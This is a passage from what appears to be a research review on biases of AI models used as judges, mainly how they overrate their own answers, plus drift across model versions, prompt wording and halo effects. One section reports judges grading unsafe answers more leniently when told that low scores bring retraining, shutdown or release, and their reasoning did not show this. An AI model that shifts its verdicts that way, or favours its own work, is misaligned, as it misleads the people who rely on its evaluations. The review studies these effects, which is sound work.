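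The share of variation between attempts can be much larger. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and differences between attempts accounted for 44.7% of the variance. This share shrinks when the graded work varies more in quality, so neither percentage is a general noise level for model judges. The essay audit's share may be smaller partly because it deliberately sampled essays from across the quality range.

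Anand points out that a study with one attempt per item can't measure noise. Sachdeva and Boudol collected one set of ratings per comment from each model, so an odd rating in their data could reflect a consistent tendency of the model or random variation. This probably matters little for average severity, which averages many ratings, but it matters more for any single comment.

### New versions and new wording

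The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. Positive numbers mean that the newer model gave higher scores to the same Portuguese essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
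| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. The Sonnet models first became more lenient and then much stricter. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would lower a school's average score by 133 points even if its pupils' writing had not changed.

Agreement with human scores changed in four of the five version pairs, rising in two and falling in two, so a developer who tracked agreement could have noticed a change. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which a new version changes its severity but agrees with human scores as well as the old one did. Repeated checks on 12 fixed essays found no shift within a single version during the study.

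These results make it risky to assume that the judge in a self-rewarding loop keeps the same standard from round to round, but they don't show how much that standard would shift. One round of self-rewarding training is a much smaller change than the one between two commercial releases, which can differ in their whole training process and may have run on different hosting software.

Minor edits to the instructions can also affect a judge. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges with such edits. To pass on a criterion, a judge needed a reliability of at least .70, and the spread in quality among answers it scored the same could change by no more than 10% between wordings. No judge met both standards on every criterion. On one set of chatbot answers, the spread changed by 3% when Gemini 2.5 Flash scored helpfulness and by 108% when it scored complexity, although its reliability was almost the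 same on both.

More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o scored how natural a conversation sounded, detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step cut its figure from 28% to 1%. But adding the reasoning step raised GPT-4o-mini's figure from 21% to 47%. Choi and colleagues fitted their statistical model to each judge separately, so their results show how steady each judge is but not whether one is stricter than another.

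The order of the questions can affect a model's ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions so that the one about genocide came first, and most models then flagged comments less readily. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful response fell by almost half.

### Telling judges what their verdict will lead to

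In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they know the consequences of a verdict. Three judges labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under neutral instructions, then labelled the same answers again with an added warning. The three warnings were that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, and that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

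The largest effect was on subtly harmful answers. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The researchers had expected that warning to make judges stricter. A keyword search of the model's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the change.

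The average effect is smaller and less certain than this example suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points over two safety benchmarks, but the falls in their detailed results for those benchmarks average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change. On one benchmark, the release warning made DeepSeek-R1 stricter with all four types of answer, though part of that change may be chance because this judge ran with some randomness.

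Because the answers stayed the same, the design isolates the effect of the wording better than comparing different sets of answers would. Some of the lost "unsafe" verdicts had been false alarms about harmless answers, so not every fall was a mistake. The retraining warning is the most relevant to self-rewarding training, where the scores do determine how the model is trained. A developer can at least leave any mention of retraining out of the grading instructions.

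### Halo and uneven standards

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model and checked whether a judge's remaining errors on different criteria rose and fell together.

Sunkavalli had predicted that model judges would show more halo than trained people, and the first comparison seemed to support this. The errors correlated at .26 for the judges and .15 for the trained raters, a difference just over the margin fixed in advance. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the trained raters had scored English essays on different criteria.

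After an independent reviewer objected, Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set, the median judge had a correlation of .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the other, it had .37, compared with .53 and .59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set.

The second comparison isn't conclusive either. The human raters' figures were between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone, but between .36 and .59 when the analysis included the judges, although the human scores were the same. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that perhaps nobody would have asked for a second test if the first had gone against the prediction. The judges showed halo either way, and scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved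 it.

Severity can also vary with the quality of the work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The judges may be avoiding extreme scores, but errors in the human scores would produce the same pattern. Some essays are in the top fifth partly because their human score was too high, and any independent judge would tend to score those essays lower.

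For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using one trained rater's scores to group the essays by quality and the other's to measure the judges' severity, so the same human error could not affect both. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges were stricter with better essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge was more lenient with better essays. Where severity changes with quality, subtracting one fixed number from all of a judge's scores can't correct every score.

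Judges can also be uneven across criteria. Cong and colleagues found that 17 small language models struggled most with the factual consistency of news summaries. Coherence showed the opposite difference, with 57.3% of cases above the human raters' median deviation and only 34.8% above the language models'. Limiting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest models raised the correlation between their quality estimates from .37 to .69. The sizes of their deviations still correlated at only .09, so the larger models agreed better with experts about quality but not about which cases were hard to judge. The study compares groups of raters, so it provides little evidence about the severity of any one model.

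In the hate speech ratings, the models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than people did, but were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally. Severity also depended on whom a comment attacked. It differed from the model's usual severity by a statistically significant amount in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

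## Studies that compare self-scores with an outside standard

A model may score its own answers highly because they are good, because it scores every answer generously, or because of self-preference. To separate these explanations, researchers compare a model's scores for its own answers with an outside standard, such as human scores, an automatic check or the verdicts of other models.

Without an outside standard, a model can seem to favour its own answers when it actually underrates them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B both judged the same pairs of answers, one written by each model. Qwen chose its own answer 52.3% of the time and Llama chose Qwen's answer 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seemed to favour itself slightly. Three unrelated models then judged the same pairs, and their combined verdict was for Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly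 underrated itself.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

The combined verdict of the three models serves as a gold judgment, a stand-in for the true result. The DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judgment:

DBG score = share of comparisons the judge awards itself − share the gold judgment awards it

Qwen's score in the example is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 percentage points. A positive score suggests self-preference. A judge's general leniency doesn't affect the score.

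The DBG score depends on the opponent, because the same bias looks much smaller when one model is clearly better than the other. In the statistical model behind the score, the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(d + b), where d is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. An unbiased judge would prefer that answer with probability σ(d). If the bias is 0.4 and the two answers are equally good, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50, a difference of 10 points. If the judge's answer is better by 3, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.95, a difference of under 2 points.

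Poor judging can also produce a high DBG score. A judge that chose at random would award itself half of the comparisons. If it deserved to win 8% of them, it would score 42 points without any preference for its own work. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models show less self-preference, but some of the drop in score may come from better judging.

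The gold judgment also has errors. It agreed with human verdicts on 74 of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a win rate, so the gold judgment is more reliable for an average over many prompts than for a single prompt.

### A regression with a self term

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores as the standard. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, which asked for summaries or answers to questions. Three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, including completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored all the answers using the same rubric.

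The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each judge's scores from several terms:

judge's score = constant + judge effect + slope × human score + self term + family term + criterion effect + error

The judge effect measures how lenient or severe a judge is, and the slope measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term applies only when another model from the judge's family wrote it. The criterion effect accounts for criteria on which models generally give higher or lower scores than people do.

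Suppose a judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self term of 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge scores an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. The regression compares answers that have the same human score, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes better answers.

The self term was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which scored its own answers especially harshly on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also showed family preference, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

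These effects were small, around 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of that size can change which of two models ranks higher. A developer could subtract the estimated self term from a judge's later scores, as long as the new answers resemble the ones in the study.

Effects this small could also come from noise in the human scores. Agreement between the raters was only 0.28 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because most answers received high scores, which left little variation to agree on. Suppose a perfectly fair judge's own answers are truly better than the others by 0.04. If half the variation in human scores among answers from the same source is noise, the regression estimates a slope of 0.5 instead of 1. It then attributes only 0.02 of the advantage to quality and the other 0.02 to the self term.

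Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested their results by replacing the human scores with average scores from an unrelated family of models, by controlling for length, and by removing the two weakest models' answers. The pattern stayed broadly the same, although the self terms shrank slightly without the weakest models. Noise in the human scores is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect. The self term could still reflect a style that the judge writes in and values more than people do.

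### Self-preference that the answers have earned

Mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions have correct answers, so they avoid noisy human scores. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used all three. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge saw every pair once in each order, so that a preference for the first or second position would not decide the result.

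Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, but they were also better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy at answering and its accuracy at judging was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was therefore justified.

In mathematics pairs where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.57% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when only the opponent's answer was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because the first is a share of the pairs where Qwen chose its own answer, while the second is a share of the pairs where its answer was wrong. For example, if Qwen had the correct answer in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and chose its own answer in 940 of those and in 34 of the other 40, then 940 of its 974 choices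 of its own answer would be right (96.5%), but it would also have chosen its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

Qwen caught very few of its own mistakes in mathematics, although the first figure alone would make it look like an excellent judge of its own work. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were generally more likely to prefer their own answer, which Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference. However, the 86% alone doesn't establish favouritism, because another model's wrong answer might have fooled Qwen just as easily.

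### The overestimation ratio

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built that comparison into their measure:

overestimation ratio = share of its own failures a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A failure is a requirement that an answer doesn't meet. The ratio divides the share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes by the share it wrongly passes for unrelated models, so a judge that passes 30% of its own and 20% of theirs has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family because family preference would otherwise make self-preference look smaller.

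Pombal and colleagues had twelve models judge their own and one another's answers against yes/no requirements. The instruction-following tasks had requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas". The programming tasks had 5,685 software tests, and the judges had to say whether the code would pass each one. The third set was 5,000 medical conversations with requirements written by people. It had no answer key, so the majority verdict of five large models was the standard.

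The table shows six of the twelve judges. The last column shows how many points, out of 100, each judge overrated its own medical answers by, after adjusting for its general leniency.

| Judge | Ratio, code | Ratio, instructions | Ratio, medical | Points, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
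| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 | +0.2 |

Objective requirements did not eliminate self-preference. On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On instruction following, eleven had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio on that task was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so the data are consistent with anything from considerable bias against its own answers to strong self-preference. Its ratio on the medical task is estimated more precisely, at between 1.44 and 1.64.

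GPT-5 can have a ratio of 20 on code and still judge most of its own work correctly, because ratios grow quickly when the denominator is tiny. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.2% of other models' failures and 4% of its own has a ratio of 20, although the difference is only 3.8 percentage points. If another judge passes 40% of other models' failures and 60% of its own, the difference is 20 points but the ratio is 1.5. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of the software tests, so it is much closer to the first judge.

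On the medical conversations, Gemma 3 4B had a ratio of 1.16, lower than GPT-5's, but it overrated its own answers by more than twice as many points as GPT-5 did. It disagreed with the standard on 29% of the medical requirements, so a small relative increase in its errors could add many undeserved points. A developer needs both the ratio, which measures how unevenly a judge treats its own failures, and the number of points, which measures how much this changes the scores.

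A good programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a poor one's, which could by itself explain GPT-5's high ratio. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping the code according to how often all twelve judges were right about it. Within the three groups that contained failures by GPT-5, its ratio ranged from 7 to 15, so the subtlety of its mistakes explains only part of its ratio of 20. The result for GPT-oss-120B was less clear. Its ratio stayed well above 1 in the two easiest groups but fell to 1.13 in the hardest, with an interval that included 1.

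On the medical conversations, the researchers also restricted the comparison to requirements that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 1.46 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.30 when it was GPT-oss-120B. Both intervals were above 1, so harder requirements can't explain the whole effect. The five-model standard probably understates the effect, because one of the five models belongs to GPT-5's family. Without that model, GPT-5's overall medical ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

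Judges were more likely to excuse their own answers when a requirement described a fault, such as being too long, and when it concerned communication or emergency referrals. Self-preference was lower on medical requirements about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

### Ranking the same answer

Some judges score their own answers low and still rank them above almost all the other models' answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* shows this with eight models, two from each of four developers, and 620 questions that practising physicians submitted. Each judge read all eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst.

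The main measure is the average rank an answer receives from the seven other judges minus the rank it receives from the judge that wrote it. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 places too high on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. All eight overrated their own answers, including the judges whose answers were the weakest.

The average ranks in this table follow from the study's win rates and rank differences:

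| Judge | Own answer's rank, by the judge itself | Same answer's rank, by the others | Places too high | Own score minus others' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones and 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. Comparing only the scores would miss this self-preference, because Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, while the other judges gave them about 4.4. Terra probably scored the competing answers even lower, although the instructions didn't require the ranking to follow the scores.

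The 93.7% also overstates the bias, because the other judges thought Terra's answers were good too. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, and the other judges largely agreed that its answers were the best. Qwen 3.5 122B won only 30.2% of its own comparisons but still ranked its answers 0.73 places too high. Neither raw scores nor win rates would have shown all three patterns.

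Ranks can understate self-preference because no answer can finish higher than first. The other judges placed Opus at 2.01 on average, so it could overrate itself by at most 1.01 places, and it overrated itself by 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 2.94 places, but it had much more room to move up, so these figures don't prove that Sol is three times as biased as Opus.

The seven outside judges also include one model from the author's family, which can hide some self-preference. Judges from an author's family, including the author itself, ranked its answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If that average weights the author and the related model equally, the two results imply that judges ranked a related model's answers about 1.15 places higher than unrelated judges did, and their own about 1.4 places higher.

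The bias was no smaller when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without any criteria (1.26 places). In simulated patient consultations, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The study's main limitation is that its outside standard is other models. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right.

### Judges err on questions they can't answer

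Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) base a general objection on this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Studies of harmful self-preference look at questions the judge got wrong, which tend to be ones it finds difficult. The judge may therefore be unable to recognize a correct answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one.

The researchers' evaluator-quality baseline adds a control. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a better answer from a reference model. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge compares that with the same reference answer. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. For tasks without an answer key, an answer is "wrong" if the outside standard rates the reference answer higher.

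The table shows how strongly judges voted for each wrong answer, as an average probability:

| Task | Judge | Own wrong answer | Other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Factual questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
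| News summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics problems a third of the time, which an earlier study would have counted as harmful self-preference. But it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so the problem was poor judging rather than favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 queries. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Only 51% of the original findings were still statistically significant.

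This is the most serious challenge to the earlier results, but the 89.6% average reduction is easy to misread. The original measure was how often a judge chose its own wrong answer. A fair judge that guessed at random would do so half the time, so even an unbiased judge would not score zero. The average also includes cases such as GPT-4's summaries, where the reduction exceeded 100% because the difference became negative. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics and Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, the reduction was about 64%, and differences of 20 points or more remained.

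Some of the findings that lost significance may also be real. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers in mathematics by 9.4 points, but it gave only 29 such answers, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The strongest models make the fewest mistakes, so this method has the least data on the models that developers are most likely to use as judges.

The control could also fail if a judge's own mistakes are especially hard for it to detect. A model that made an algebra error while solving a problem might make the same error while checking the solution. To test this, the researchers limited the other models' wrong answers to those that reached the same wrong result as the judge. The results were consistent with the main analysis, though less precise.

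The objection applies fully to the 86% figure from Chen and colleagues and also affects the DBG score, which rises when a weak model guesses. It is less damaging to the Play Favorites regression, the overestimation ratio and the medical rankings, which all compare a judge's treatment of its own answers with its treatment of others'. The comparison of requirements that GPT-5 and another model both failed is close to the control Roytburg and colleagues recommend, and GPT-5 still favored itself in that comparison.

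More reasoning can make a judge better overall without making it equally good at finding its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues reported that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before the verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the new control, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found something similar on instruction following. With a high reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its overestimation ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

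### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to remove differences in quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt formed an equal-quality pair if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

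Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. The researchers calculated a baseline from pairs in which other models had written both answers:

self-preference = how often the judge firmly chooses its own answer − how often it firmly chooses a given answer by another model

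LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its self-preference was −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero.

A judge can have a result close to zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B firmly chose its own answer in 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline, because its choice almost always changed when the order of the answers did. The researchers therefore also tested whether each judge could recognize the better of two answers when one was much better.

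Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove the effect of general style preferences, but it can't do so completely. It counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of those pairs on which the judge makes a firm choice. This corrects for indecision, but a judge that likes bulleted lists and writes many of them would still choose its own answers more often than the baseline predicts.

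The results also depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equally good. Their scores correlated moderately (0.66). In a check on 1,000 answers, including many pairs that were hard to tell apart, the method agreed with three human experts 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's style, Claude's answers would be slightly worse than the answers paired with them, and some of Claude's apparent bias against itself would be accurate scoring.

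Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both this study and the one by Pombal and colleagues, and the results differed widely. It favoured other models' answers in the equal-quality pairs, but on code it was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On the medical conversations, its ratio was 0.93, statistically indistinguishable from 1. The tasks, grading formats and standards all differed, so it's unclear which of these caused the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's published self-preference figure will hold on a new training task.

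## Experiments that change authorship, labels or style

A judge model may overrate its own answers because it recognizes them, because it favors any text to which it assigns high probability, or because it shares training data with the author. Comparing its scores with an outside standard can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have changed an answer's wording, its label or the training of the model that wrote it, and checked whether the verdict changes.

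### Training judges to recognize their own summaries

The recognition explanation comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized news articles from two collections, one with single-sentence summaries and the other with short lists of highlights. Each model was given pairs of unlabelled summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model. It had to identify its own summary and, in a separate request, choose the one it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

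The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognize its own summaries to test whether this would make it prefer them. The scores below are average confidences, where 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition, sentences | Self-preference, sentences | Recognition, highlights | Self-preference, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
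| Recognition, 500 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Picking the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The recognition training used only single-sentence summaries, but both scores also rose on the highlights. Llama 2 followed the pattern less closely, and its recognition scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.79 after 500 examples.

The last row comes from a control in which the model learned to pick the longer summary, using highlights. Such controls fall on the same line as the recognition runs, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning itself doesn't distort the relationship between recognition and preference. But the controls could also fall on that line because all the tasks show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to pick by length may keep doing so whatever the question, and its recognition and preference scores would then match without one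 causing the other. Recognition training could have the same effect. The researchers describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

Recognition was also weaker when a model saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 then almost always denied having written the summary, even when it had. Yuan and colleagues' loop scores answers one at a time, so results from paired comparisons may overstate how well a judge in such a loop can recognize its own work.

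### Swapping two words, then rewriting the whole answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, disguised the answers without changing the judges. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each then judged pairs in which one answer was correct and the other wrong. In pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming to have written an answer had a correlation of 0.63 with preferring it.

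A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. All five judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. So did four additional judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts before | Correct verdicts after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
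| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The verdicts in the table cover only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. Lower quality probably doesn't explain the change, because human raters saw no difference between the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and the same swaps had much less influence on judges that hadn't written either answer.

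It's less clear that the swaps worked by preventing recognition. Mistral improved the most, although it had identified its own answers in only 8.3% of cases before the swaps. Familiarity preference, a judge's tendency to favor text to which it assigns high probability, would explain the improvement equally well. A model tends to assign high probability to its own wording, and an unexpected synonym lowers that probability. Mahbub and Feng took the idea for the swaps from detectors of machine-written text that rely on this effect.

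The swaps can also lead a judge to reject the correct answer. When pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct were also included, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.

Even if changing a few words helps, removing every difference in style can make self-preference worse. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, the judges recognized their own answers more often and harmful self-preference increased. With the style no longer different, the judges seemed to pick the answer they agreed with, both when asked which was better and when asked which they had written.

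This result counts against a simple version of the familiarity explanation, because paraphrasing should have made the competing answer more probable to the judge and therefore more attractive. But the human quality check covered the synonym swaps and not the paraphrases, so paraphrasing may have weakened some correct answers.

Another test swapped the explanations, so the judge's chosen option appeared with the competitor's explanation and the competitor's option with the judge's. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the competitor's correct option when their own explanation came with it. For the two weaker judges, the competitor's explanation reinforced their original wrong choice.

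Judges therefore seem to use at least two cues to recognise their own answers. They rely on wording when it differs and on content when the wording matches. But recognition by content is hard to distinguish from an error about which answer is correct. A judge that wrongly treats option B as correct will favour an answer that argues for B, whoever wrote it. Rewriting can't remove that preference without changing what the answer claims.

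When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for poor judging to the same kind of comparison, Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by about 6 to 8 points more than other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the difference was negative, so their apparent self-preference probably came only from poor judging.

Code allows a cleaner test of style because it can be restyled without changing its output. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty code with correct code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%. Again, the verdicts improved without a matching fall in the model's recognition of its own code, which was 13.6% before restyling and 14.3% after. Judging by the percentages, the test used only about 22 pairs.

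#### Changing the judge's internal activity

Activation steering changes the judge model rather than the answer it grades. Researchers look for a direction along which the model's internal activity differs between biased and unbiased verdicts, then shift the activity along it while the model judges. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), three of four steering directions reversed 97% of the biased votes.

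Steering reversed undeserved votes that the judge had cast for its own answers, but it also overturned roughly half of the votes in which the judge had rightly preferred its own answer, according to Mahbub and Feng. The share of undeserved votes reversed means little without the effect on correct votes, because a judge that always voted against itself would reverse 100% of the undeserved ones. Steering can clearly influence self-preference, but it hasn't isolated the undeserved part.

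### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style by having ten models choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 elements and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. Their choices still followed a pattern, and a simple classifier identified the right model for 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

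In the blind part of the experiment, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers controlled for quality and severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, which seemed statistically significant when they assumed that all judges had the same self-preference. When they let it vary between judges, the estimate stayed at 0.18, but its 95% confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither was the judges' small bias against their own work on originality.

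Individual judges could still be biased even though their average self-preference was not significant. Self-preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. If it follows a normal distribution, about a third of such judges would underrate their own work and many others would overrate it considerably. Two judges barely distinguished between selections, and leaving them out reduced the average to 0.003.

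The researchers then added labels. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally in the blind part. Each judge had only 30 selections of its own, so some appeared in more than one pair. The judge scored both selections in every pair three times under the label "your own selection" and three times under "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true.

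The judges responded in different ways. The table shows the change from the blind score:

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The real author made a difference of only 0.02 points. But matching on a judge's own blind scores removes any self-preference those scores already contained, so this result isn't evidence that authorship is irrelevant without a label.

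The labels also affected the scores of 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The judges may associate their own work with particular strengths and weaknesses rather than just prefer it.

In an earlier version of this test, Panickssery and colleagues attached model names to the summaries. Swapping the names reduced GPT-4's preference for its own single-sentence summaries from 0.73 to 0.32, but reduced its preference for its own highlights only from 0.94 to 0.89. Named labels also let a model's reputation influence the judgment, which the anonymous labels avoid.

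Both experiments show that judges use information about authorship when they have it, but not that they can work out who wrote an unlabelled answer. Developers can avoid the label effect by not telling the judge that an answer is its own, although this won't remove other causes of self-preference.

### Liking for probable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that recognition is unnecessary. A judge may simply prefer familiar text, and its own text is usually the most familiar. They measured familiarity with perplexity:

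perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.25, the perplexity is 4.

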